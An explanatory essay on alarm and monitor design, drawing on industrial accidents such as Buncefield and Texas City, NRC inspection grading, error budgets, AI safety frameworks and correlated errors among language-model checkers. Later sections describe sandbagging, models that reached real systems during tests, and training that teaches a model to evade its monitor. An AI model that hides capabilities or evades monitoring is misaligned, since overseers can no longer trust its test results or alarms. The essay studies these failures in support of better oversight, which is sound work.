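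On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the alarm printer ran more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. The firm that designed the plant had recognized the danger of too many alarms but never solved the problem. Alarms had also lost much of their meaning in normal operation. A shift supervisor told the Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room.

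Fewer alarms might not have prevented the damage to the core. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They had also learned to worry about too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling that would have prevented the damage.

Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994, an electrical storm had upset the plant, and a valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. Staff faced a barrage of alarms for five hours, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. In the last 11 minutes, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Alarm priorities were little help because about 87 percent of the alarms were high priority.

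HSE now advises that every alarm should be useful, have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. A light that only confirms normal operation, or an alarm that nobody can act on, fails this test. The best-known numerical targets come from a guide by EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* summarizes them as no more than one alarm per operator every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The guide is still in use, and its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems*, appeared in November 2024. Emerson, which makes control systems, gives typical targets of about 80 percent low-priority, 15 percent medium-priority and 5 percent high-priority alarms.

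Plants can miss these targets by a wide margin. Human Factors 101 quotes an account of an Esso site where operators normally dealt with 300 or 400 alarms a day and once received 8,500 in a 12-hour shift. HSE's *Control systems* says that exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce the usual failure rate of one response in ten, but to no better than one in a hundred.

A false alarm therefore does more harm than wasting the time it takes to check. Each one makes people slightly less likely to respond to the next alarm, so real alarms prevent less loss. An attacker can exploit this. Axelsson mentions old advice that the best time to get past an alarm system is during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

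### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Raising the threshold would give reviewers fewer cases to examine, but the monitor would also miss more harmful actions. Staged review avoids some of this trade-off. A check that uses few resources examines every case with a low threshold, and a more resource-intensive check examines only the cases that the first one flags.

Suppose a simple program screens the million actions for a hundredth of a cent each and flags 10,010, as before. A more capable AI model then examines these for 5 cents each. It flags 95 percent of the harmful actions among them and 1 percent of the harmless ones, so about 109 cases reach a person, and 9 of them are real. This costs about $1,150 in total, with $100 for the program, $500 for the model and $550 for the person. Having people review all 10,010 alarms would cost about $50,000, and so would running the more capable model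 on every action, even before anyone reviewed its alarms.

About one alarm in 12 is now real, up from one in a thousand, so alarms are much easier to take seriously. But the overall hit rate falls from 99 to 94 percent, because the second check can dismiss a real case but cannot recover one that the program missed. Designers should therefore set the first threshold low and let the later checks remove the false alarms. The automated first check becomes more important as the volume grows. One AI developer searched 481 million transcripts, far more than people could read.

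The savings also depend on the two checks making different mistakes. If the model wrongly flags half of the harmless actions that the program flags, about 5,000 false alarms will reach a person. A poor first check can spoil the arrangement, as it did when Felicia and colleagues used text patterns to choose which cases a language model would judge.

Reading a sample of the unflagged actions doesn't work well for finding rare misses. If a reviewer reads 3,000 of them and finds nothing harmful, then by the rule of three, the result is still consistent with one harmful action in 1,000, or about 990 among all the unflagged actions. Planting harmful actions is a much more efficient test.

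### Sorting alarms by severity

Triage means deciding which findings a person should see first, or at all. Boston and colleagues tested triage as part of their experiment with fictional audit files. Their monitors examined 220 runs of an AI system, and a fixed rule sent each finding to a person or to automated tracking according to its severity. The rule sent 243 findings to people and the other 10,210 to automated tracking, which cut the number for human review by a factor of 43.

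This saving is real, but the test did not show that the right findings reached people. The planted errors had not changed the pattern of findings, so a finding gave no information about whether a file contained an error, and no threshold or sorting rule could have fixed that. Of the 243 findings that went to people, 220 came from a quirk of the test setup. Hidden files created by a Mac doubled the monitor's expected document count, so it reported missing documents in every run.

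One monitor detected the system's most important defect, which was that it treated every document as an invoice. The monitor reported this 10,057 times, but the rule classed each report as marginal and sent it to automated tracking. Each report may well have been minor by itself, but 46 nearly identical reports in every run indicated a serious fault. Grouping repeated findings before sorting them would have reduced these reports to a single item for a person to investigate.

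Four of the five researchers work for Reins AI, which has a commercial interest in this kind of monitoring. The researchers disclose the problem with the hidden files. They acknowledge that they tested only one system with two known defects, and that their proposal for monitoring more mature systems is still a prediction.

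## Risk measures that people can see and act on

An alarm concerns a single event, but a count of alarms over several months can show that the whole system has become more dangerous, even if people dealt with every alarm correctly.

Suppose fuel at the depot reaches the switch near the rim once in the first quarter of the year, once in the second and six times in the third. Each time, the switch stops the pump and nothing spills. Fuel gets that high only when the gauge or the controller has failed, so these failures are now six times as frequent, though the staff may regard all eight alarms as successes. If the switch fails to stop the pump one time in 100, the depot could expect an overflow about every 25 years at the earlier rate and about every four years at the new one. The quarterly count of alarms is a risk indicator, a regularly measured quantity that stands for the level of a risk.

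The count helps only if it leads to action. Before collecting any figures, the managers should define exactly what they will count, such as deliveries per quarter in which fuel reaches the switch. They should also set a threshold beforehand, say three, because managers who choose one afterwards tend to set it just above the latest figure. They should make someone responsible for the number and agree on the action the threshold triggers, such as closing the tank until a technician has inspected the gauge. They should display the figure openly so that it is harder for a busy manager to ignore.

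### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators count past failures or harm, such as spills and injuries. Leading indicators measure conditions that make failures more likely, such as overdue inspections. Whether an indicator is lagging or leading depends on the failure in question. Fuel reaching the switch is a lagging sign that the gauge has failed and a leading sign of an overflow.

Lagging indicators are hard to dispute but slow to change when the failure is rare. With 24 high levels a year and a switch that misses one in 100, the depot has a 79 percent chance of a year without a spill. Leading indicators provide more data, but somebody has to show that they are related to the harm. A depot could inspect every float on time and still have spills if the inspections miss the residue.

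At BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, managers relied on the wrong lagging indicator. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower about 52 meters tall. Its level gauge covered only the bottom few meters, and it showed a falling level of less than 3 meters when the liquid had reached about 48 meters. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid escaped through a vent stack and the vapor exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

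The refinery's injury rate for 2004 was one of the lowest in its history. Such rates mostly reflect frequent accidents like falls and cuts, which have different causes from explosions. But the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that leaks and other escapes from equipment had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Three workers had also died in accidents at the site in 2004. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe.

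The Board recommended a national standard for process safety indicators, and the American Petroleum Institute published one in 2010. It has four tiers, the first two of which count larger and smaller releases of hazardous material. The third counts challenges to safety systems, and the fourth covers the upkeep of safeguards, such as overdue inspections. Companies report the first two tiers publicly and use the others mainly within each site, so outsiders rarely see the leading indicators. One reason is that sites define their fourth-tier measures differently, so a public ranking based on them would mean little.

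### Grading findings at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tied risk measures to predefined responses since April 2000. Critics saw its previous rating system as inconsistent, highly subjective and not transparent, according to NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* adds that the old ratings came out only about every two years and that low scores led to little besides observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of the old system's last ten years on a watch list.

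The new process has two kinds of input. Plant operators report performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns. NRC inspectors also look for deficiencies, meaning failures to meet a requirement that the operator could reasonably have foreseen and corrected. If a deficiency is more than minor, it becomes a finding and receives a color. The limits for the colors appear in NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026):

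| Color | Increase in the yearly frequency of core damage | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Very low |
| White | Above 1 in 1,000,000, up to 1 in 100,000 | Low |
| Yellow | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | High |

For example, suppose a poor maintenance procedure leaves a backup pump broken for 73 days, a fifth of a year. If the plant's risk model puts the frequency of core damage 2 in 100,000 a year higher while the pump is broken, the increase averaged over the year is

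2/100,000 × 73/365 = 4/1,000,000

The finding is white. If the operator had found and repaired the pump after a week, the increase would have been about 0.4 in a million and the finding would have been green. The color therefore depends partly on how quickly someone detects the fault. The finding is about the maintenance procedure, because the NRC treats the broken pump as a consequence of deficient work.

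The NRC combines the colors of a plant's findings and indicators in a five-column table called the action matrix. Reactors in the first column receive only the standard inspections. Before 2026, one white finding or indicator moved a reactor to the second column, one yellow to the third and one red to the fourth. The responses range from management meetings to shutdown orders, according to NRC's *2Q/2000 ROP Action Matrix Summary*. Anyone can look up a reactor's colors in NRC's quarterly *Plant Summaries*. For 2025, 90 reactors were in the first column and five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The five had one or two issues of low significance to resolve.

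The NRC's process for assigning colors to findings is too slow to serve as an alarm. The NRC aims to settle the color of a potentially serious finding within 255 days, and an operator has to deal with a broken pump long before then. The color helps determine how closely the NRC will watch the plant afterwards.

### Fewer inspections and fewer findings

The NRC has recently scaled the process back. In July 2025 its inspectors began examining the minimum number of samples each procedure allows, instead of aiming for an average number as before. In March 2026 the Commission approved further cuts. Together with proposed changes to security inspections, these cuts reduce standard inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

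New rules for separating minor deficiencies from green findings took effect on May 18, 2026. In examples from the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a deficiency is now minor if the safety system could still do its job without repair or a workaround, and green if the system needed either. The limits between green, white, yellow and red did not change, but NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) reports revised criteria for entering the second, third and fourth columns of the action matrix.

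NRC staff justified the cuts with 25 years of data. The yearly number of "precursor" events, which bring a plant closer to an accident, had fallen by about 60 percent. Reactor shutdowns since 2020 had occurred at roughly half the rate of the first five years. The average yearly number of findings above green had been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014. The staff acknowledged that revised security thresholds explained part of this last decline, but attributed much of it to plant modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous.

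Green findings were less reliable evidence. Those that became apparent through their effect on equipment or operations fell by 25 to 50 percent over 20 years. Those that inspectors had to find fell much more steeply from 2015 to 2020 and then rose again. The NRC had given its inspectors new guidance on what to record, and the pandemic had disrupted inspections. The number of findings therefore depends on the inspectors as well as the plants. With fewer inspection hours and a higher threshold for recording findings, the number is likely to fall again even if the plants do not improve.

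Shutdowns and precursor events are better measures for judging the new policy because they depend less on how thoroughly inspectors look. According to NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the Commission has ordered a review of the combined effect of the changes and allowed for more inspections if safety declines significantly.

### Spending an error budget

Large online services handle so many requests that some always fail, but engineers can limit how many failures are acceptable. They choose a target, such as 99.9 percent availability, and call the remaining 0.1 percent the error budget. Over 30 days (43,200 minutes), this budget allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. If availability is measured by requests, it allows 1,000 failures out of every million.

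Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains how to raise an alarm before the budget runs out. (An SLO, or service level objective, is the availability target.) The burn rate is the actual rate of failure divided by the permitted rate. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days, or 720 hours. The share of the budget used is

burn rate × hours elapsed / 720

At 14.4 times the permitted rate, one hour uses 14.4/720, or 2 percent. Google suggests three alerts as a starting point:

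| Burn rate | Measured over | Budget used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4 | 1 hour | 2% | Call an engineer at once |
| 6 | 6 hours | 5% | Call an engineer at once |
| 1 | 3 days | 10% | Open a ticket for the next working day |

In a total outage, the burn rate is 1,000 and the first alert goes off after about 52 seconds. The third alert catches slow problems that would otherwise go unnoticed.

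These alerts warn of a current problem. The remaining error budget is a risk indicator that helps a team make the slower decision of whether to keep changing the software. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out rules for a fictional game service. If the service has exceeded its budget for the past four weeks, the team halts all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. If one incident uses more than 20 percent of the budget, the team must investigate it and commit to addressing the root cause. Disputes go to the chief technology officer. Halting releases makes sense because changes cause roughly 70 percent of Google's outages.

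A freeze on releases has its own risks, though. Google Cloud (2018) warns that developers may keep writing new features during a freeze, so the changes pile up. Its engineers expect an unusually large number of failures in the week after a freeze for an event like Black Friday.

The method also needs a budget large enough to measure. A service with 10 requests an hour and a 99.9 percent target is allowed only seven failures a month, so each one uses about 14 percent of its budget. At a target of 99.999 percent, a total outage exhausts the monthly budget in 26 seconds, possibly before anyone receives the alert. Google advises making total outages extremely unlikely, for example by releasing each change to 1 percent of users first. A fault that affects only those users takes 43 minutes to exhaust the same budget.

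An error budget works because each failure it allows does little harm. A refinery could not accept a set number of explosions each year, but it could set a budget for the events that precede them, such as liquid rising above its normal limit.

### Capability thresholds at AI companies

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses these frameworks using two concepts from risk management. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of a risk, and a key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold, or the company should pause development or deployment until it does.

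For example, a company might test whether a model can guide novices through dangerous laboratory work. If the novices complete half the steps, the company could require that no more than 1 percent of attempts to get around the model's safeguards succeed.

Most frameworks use capability thresholds as triggers. Capability is a leading indicator, because a company can test for it before releasing the model. But Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate. The harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model, what they target and how they would do it. The risk can therefore rise while the score stays the same, for instance if dangerous equipment becomes cheaper.

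Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must set similar triggers. They must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based at least on the model's capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. They must also explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. The code leaves the choice of numbers to the developers. Signing it is one way to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act.

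### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. A framework could score from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (the highest possible standard) on each criterion. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

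Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A framework that combined the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another. The results were poor on several features that make an indicator usable:

| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
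| Numerical thresholds for risk | 8 of 12 companies scored 10% or less |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | No company scored above 10% |
| Regular schedule of capability tests | 7 of 12 scored 10% or less, but Anthropic scored 100% |
| Clear responsibility for each risk | 9 of 12 scored 25% or less |
| Commitment to stop if safeguards fall short | The best four scored 50% |
| Public reporting of risks | The best four scored 75% |

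Many thresholds relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what would count as meaningful. OpenAI was more specific about AI that speeds up AI research. One of its thresholds was a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company stated the probability at which a harm of a given severity would become unacceptable.

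These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises. A framework can earn credit for a clear threshold that is far too high. The percentages involve judgment, and like FMEA ratings, they don't show that a company with twice the score is twice as safe. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The low scores are still good evidence that outsiders cannot use most of these documents to predict when a company would stop.

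Some thresholds have also become vaguer. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills, and in August the final framework left the thresholds out. Changing a threshold can be reasonable when people learn more about a risk, but a company should explain the change. Anthropic gave a long explanation in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

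### Numbers for harms nobody has seen

One objection to numerical thresholds is that they make guesses look precise when the harm is unprecedented. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose systems. A company that announced a 0.3 percent chance of catastrophe would have little evidence for the figure.

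The NRC cannot observe its one-in-a-million threshold directly either. By the rule of three, the 95 US reactors that NucNet counts would have to run for more than 30,000 years without core damage to establish a rate that low. The agency's risk models instead combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, and engineers can measure many of those rates. The NRC also calls its approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based" because it considers evidence besides the calculated number. AI developers have no comparable list of parts with known failure rates, so the nuclear example only partly answers the objection.

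A better approach is to measure things that people can count. If a company tries 300 representative attacks on a model's safeguards and none succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the success rate. This bound comes from real measurement, though it doesn't cover kinds of attack that nobody tried. By contrast, an honest estimate of the probability of a catastrophe may be a wide range. A range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 would cover all four of the NRC's colors, showing decision-makers that they shouldn't base their response on the estimate alone. Touzet and colleagues accept descriptive categories where numbers are not feasible.

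Vague wording such as "meaningful uplift" postpones the guess about what qualifies until a model is nearly ready for release, when the company has the most to lose by stopping.

### When the measure becomes the target

The other objection is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Once people are judged by a measure, they have a reason to improve the number without improving what it stands for. Managers with an injury target may discourage workers from reporting injuries. A software team may lower its availability target or classify failures as something else. AI developers may train a model to do well on a particular safety test.

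This is a strong argument against relying on one number, but without measurement managers would have only their impressions, which people can also manipulate. One precaution is Thurgood's policy, which requires a team to work on reliability if misclassified errors have hidden the fact that it exceeded its error budget. Combining leading and lagging indicators also makes manipulation harder, since a refinery that hides overdue inspections may still have leaks. Rewarding honest reports helps too, because a site that reports more near-accidents may be more careful about recording them.

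Independent checks are especially important when the people who supply a number benefit from it. The NRC used to have a separate inspection procedure for verifying the indicators that plants report. Its staff proposed folding the essential parts into other procedures because the checks had found very few problems. That record is reassuring, but operators knew at the time that someone would check their reports.

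An AI system might itself distort the measurement. Stelling and colleagues mention "sandbagging", in which a model conceals a dangerous capability during a test so that its score stays below the threshold that would trigger stronger safeguards. Outside testers with different methods might notice the concealed capability, but none of the twelve frameworks contained a commitment to let them report their findings without interference.

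## Whether the monitor fails together with the system it watches

A monitor reduces risk only if it works when the system fails, and it may be least likely to work then. Suppose the depot's gauge fails 1 percent of the time and the backup switch also fails 1 percent of the time. The probability that both fail is

P(gauge fails) × P(switch fails, given that the gauge has failed)

If the gauge and the switch each have a 1 percent chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But if the residue that jams the gauge's float also tends to jam the switch, the chance that the switch fails when the gauge has failed could be 10 or 50 percent. Testing the switch by itself would still show a 1 percent failure rate.

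### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause disables two or more safeguards at once. The most widely used way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that such a cause disables all the safeguards together. If β is 10 percent, the depot's two safeguards fail together with probability

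0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

This is about 11 times in 10,000, compared with once if the failures were independent. The shared cause accounts for almost all of it, so adding a third safeguard of the same kind hardly helps:

| Failures with a shared cause (β) | Two safeguards fail together, per 10,000 demands | Three fail together, per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.01 |
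| 1% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 10.8 | 10.0 |

In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist in IEC 61508 that gives a β between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and valves. They report criticism that the checklist's questions are ambiguous and its scores somewhat arbitrary. The result is therefore a rough estimate, but assuming a β of zero would usually be worse.

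They also distinguish the root cause from the "coupling factor" that exposes several safeguards to it, such as a shared design, location, procedure or maintenance crew. The depot can remove the root cause by filtering the residue out of the fuel, or remove the coupling factor by buying a switch without a float.

The timing of tests also affects how often both safeguards are broken at once. If technicians test both on the same day each year, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. Suppose each one's probability of having failed climbs from zero to 2 percent over the year, averaging 1 percent. Even with no shared cause, the probability that both are broken averages 1.3 in 10,000. Testing them six months apart lowers this to about 0.8 in 10,000.

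### The Buncefield explosion

On the evening of December 10, 2005, a pipeline began delivering gasoline to Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the accident, the tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 the next morning, so the control room display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. The gauge's three alarms all relied on the same reading, so none sounded. A separate switch near the top of the tank should have closed the valves and sounded a final alarm, but it did not respond either. At 5:37 gasoline began to pour out of vents in the roof.

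The vapor spread into a cloud about 360 meters across. Truck drivers and members of the public noticed it and alerted the staff. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured more than 40 people. Nobody died, partly because the neighboring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks and burned for five days.

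The gauge stuck two and a half hours before the spill, so a working monitor would have given the staff plenty of time. They also had earlier warnings, because the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Nobody established why it kept sticking. The operations manager did not know how often it happened, because the staff had not entered these failures in the defect log.

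The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever simulated a full tank and set off the alarm. Lowering it disabled the switch on Tank 912, because that position was useful only in tanks where the same model detected low levels. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever in the middle between tests. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock only prevented tampering, and they installed the switch without it. Testing could therefore disable the switch, because the lever could stay in the lower position or fall into it afterward. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warned other depots that such a switch could pass its test and still not work in normal use.

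The gauge and the switch failed in different ways, so no single physical cause disabled both. But Motherwell had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the site's managers did not track the reliability of either. The regulators add that each device's unreliability made the site depend more on the other. One supervisor had asked for another backup switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable.

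Independence alone would not have prevented the overflow, though. With its lever down, the switch would fail every time, so the chance of an overflow was the chance that the gauge would stick during a delivery and nobody would notice. Multiplying two small failure rates would have underestimated this chance even if the failures had been unrelated.

The containment walls around the tanks also leaked at their joints and where pipes passed through them, and fuel and firefighting chemicals reached the groundwater. Fuel drained into a lagoon that was meant to supply water for firefighting, and the lagoon then overflowed and flooded the pump house. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

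### How much silence proves

A disabled monitor raises no alarm, and neither does a working one that detects no problem, so the absence of an alarm is evidence of safety only to the extent that the monitor is likely to be working.

Suppose the odds of a fault are 1 to 99 and a working monitor misses 1 percent of faults. If the monitor is certainly working, silence lowers the odds to about 1 to 9,900. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the monitor is dead. The probability of silence during a fault rises from 1 percent to

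0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

The monitor's silence now lowers the odds of a fault only to about 1 to 900. Making the monitor more sensitive barely changes this, because even if it never missed a fault while working, its silence could not reduce the odds by more than a factor of ten. Lowering them much further requires reducing the chance that the monitor is dead.

Searches of past records can also miss incidents. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, describes Anthropic's review of its records for incidents in which its models had reached real computer systems during tests. The initial review missed one, which the company found only when it examined sessions it had left out. Raftari concludes that a review that finds no incidents is weak evidence that none occurred, unless the organization can show that its records are complete and that its search would have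 found an incident.

### Testing the monitor and keeping it separate

The most direct remedy is to test the monitor with planted faults and then check that it is back in service. At Buncefield, someone needed to confirm the lever's position after every test. The manufacturer later added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping below the middle, so nobody had to remember to check.

Software makes it easy to test a monitor often. A company could insert a known harmful example into its monitor's input every hour and call an engineer if no alarm follows. If the monitor stopped working altogether, someone would find out within about an hour. A monitor could still pass this test while missing other harmful examples.

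Another remedy is an alarm that sounds when the monitor itself fails. At 550 cubic meters an hour, the level in Tank 912 should have risen by about 1.5 percent of the tank's capacity every ten minutes, so a constant reading during a delivery was suspicious. The regulators write that later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm when the level did not rise as expected. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes a similar function that was already installed but apparently not set up correctly for this tank. In either case, comparing the level with the flow would have required better data, because the supervisors could not see the flow rate in the pipeline supplying the tank and did not know that it rose to 900 cubic meters an hour shortly before the explosion.

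An alarm for a failed monitor is useful only if people treat the failure as a reason to stop using the system it watches. In April 2004 the staff at Buncefield knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 was not working, but they kept using the tank and did not get a replacement switch until July.

A monitor designed differently from the system it watches is less likely to share its faults. Rushby points out that if engineers derive a monitor's definition of normal behavior from a program's own code, that definition will include any bugs in the program. An AI monitor can similarly inherit a mistake from the model it watches, as when one developer's monitor accepted a model's mistaken account of its surroundings. However, Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diverse designs because they add complexity and can lead to maintenance errors.

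The gauge and the switch at Buncefield already worked in different ways, so different designs alone don't prevent a shared failure. Making different people responsible for each device might have helped more. If a second contractor had maintained the switch and reported to someone other than the manager responsible for deliveries, one firm's misunderstanding or one manager's workload would have been less likely to affect both devices.

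### Separate programmers, same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped that separate teams would produce programs with independent faults. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the task. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every program.

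Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Some pairs were much worse than this average. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on 936, including all of those 323. If their failures had been independent, they would probably have had none in common. Comparing the two programs' answers could still have exposed a failure if their wrong answers differed, but the California program never gave the right answer when the Virginia program failed.

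The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but can give the wrong result when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Similar training doesn't seem to explain the overlap, because the shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder and mislead people in the same way. They acknowledged that they had tested only one small program, and that using several versions might still improve reliability, though by less than the theory predicted.

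Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many made the same geometric mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contained them.

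Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting is a good defense against a fault that only one program has, but it can't correct a fault that all three share.

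### When one language model checks another

Developers often use one language model to check another's work, and recent measurements suggest that different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did accurate models, even those from different companies.

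In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the failing models gave the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the effective number of votes was

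9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more similar models to the panel could not raise this number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these items were sentences ambiguous enough for people to disagree about, so not every "error" was a clear mistake. Agreement still had some value, since the panel was right 91 percent of the time when it was unanimous, compared with 72 percent overall.

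Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that separates accuracy from correlation. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a model and its checker each accept 10 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 1 percent of false claims, but a correlation of 0.3 raises this overlap to 3.7 percent. The checker then misses 37 percent of the model's errors, although it accepts only 10 percent of false claims overall. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would reduce the overlap to 2.8 percent, while halving the checker's error rate instead would reduce it to 2.5 percent.

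The experiment by Gorbett and colleagues supports putting a checker's accuracy ahead of whether it comes from another company. They used simple classifiers called probes to read the judgments of 15 models from their internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

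These studies mostly asked several models the same question, whereas a monitor usually has a different task from the model it watches. Spotting a dangerous command may be easier than doing the work that led to it, which would reduce the overlap between the two models' errors. But Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may overlap more when one model judges another's output. A developer can test a particular pair by collecting cases in which the watched model went wrong and measuring how many the monitor catches. The monitor's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to that number. It also helps to add checks that don't depend on a language model's judgment, such as a fixed rule that blocks the deletion of any database.

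### Training a system against its monitor

A monitor can also lose its value when people use its signal to improve the system. If developers train an AI model on a score that penalizes alarms, training favors any change that produces fewer alarms, whether or not the model behaves better.

Suppose a model acts harmfully in 100 of 1,000 test runs, and the monitor flags 90 of them. After training that rewards the model for fewer flags, the monitor flags only nine. The model may now act harmfully in ten runs, with the monitor still catching 90 percent, or it may still act harmfully in 100, with the monitor catching 9 percent. The number of flags and the reward are the same in both cases, so neither can show which one occurred. The model can learn to evade the monitor without intending to deceive, because training that keeps whatever changes reduce flags may produce either less harmful behavior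 or harmful behavior that the monitor misses.

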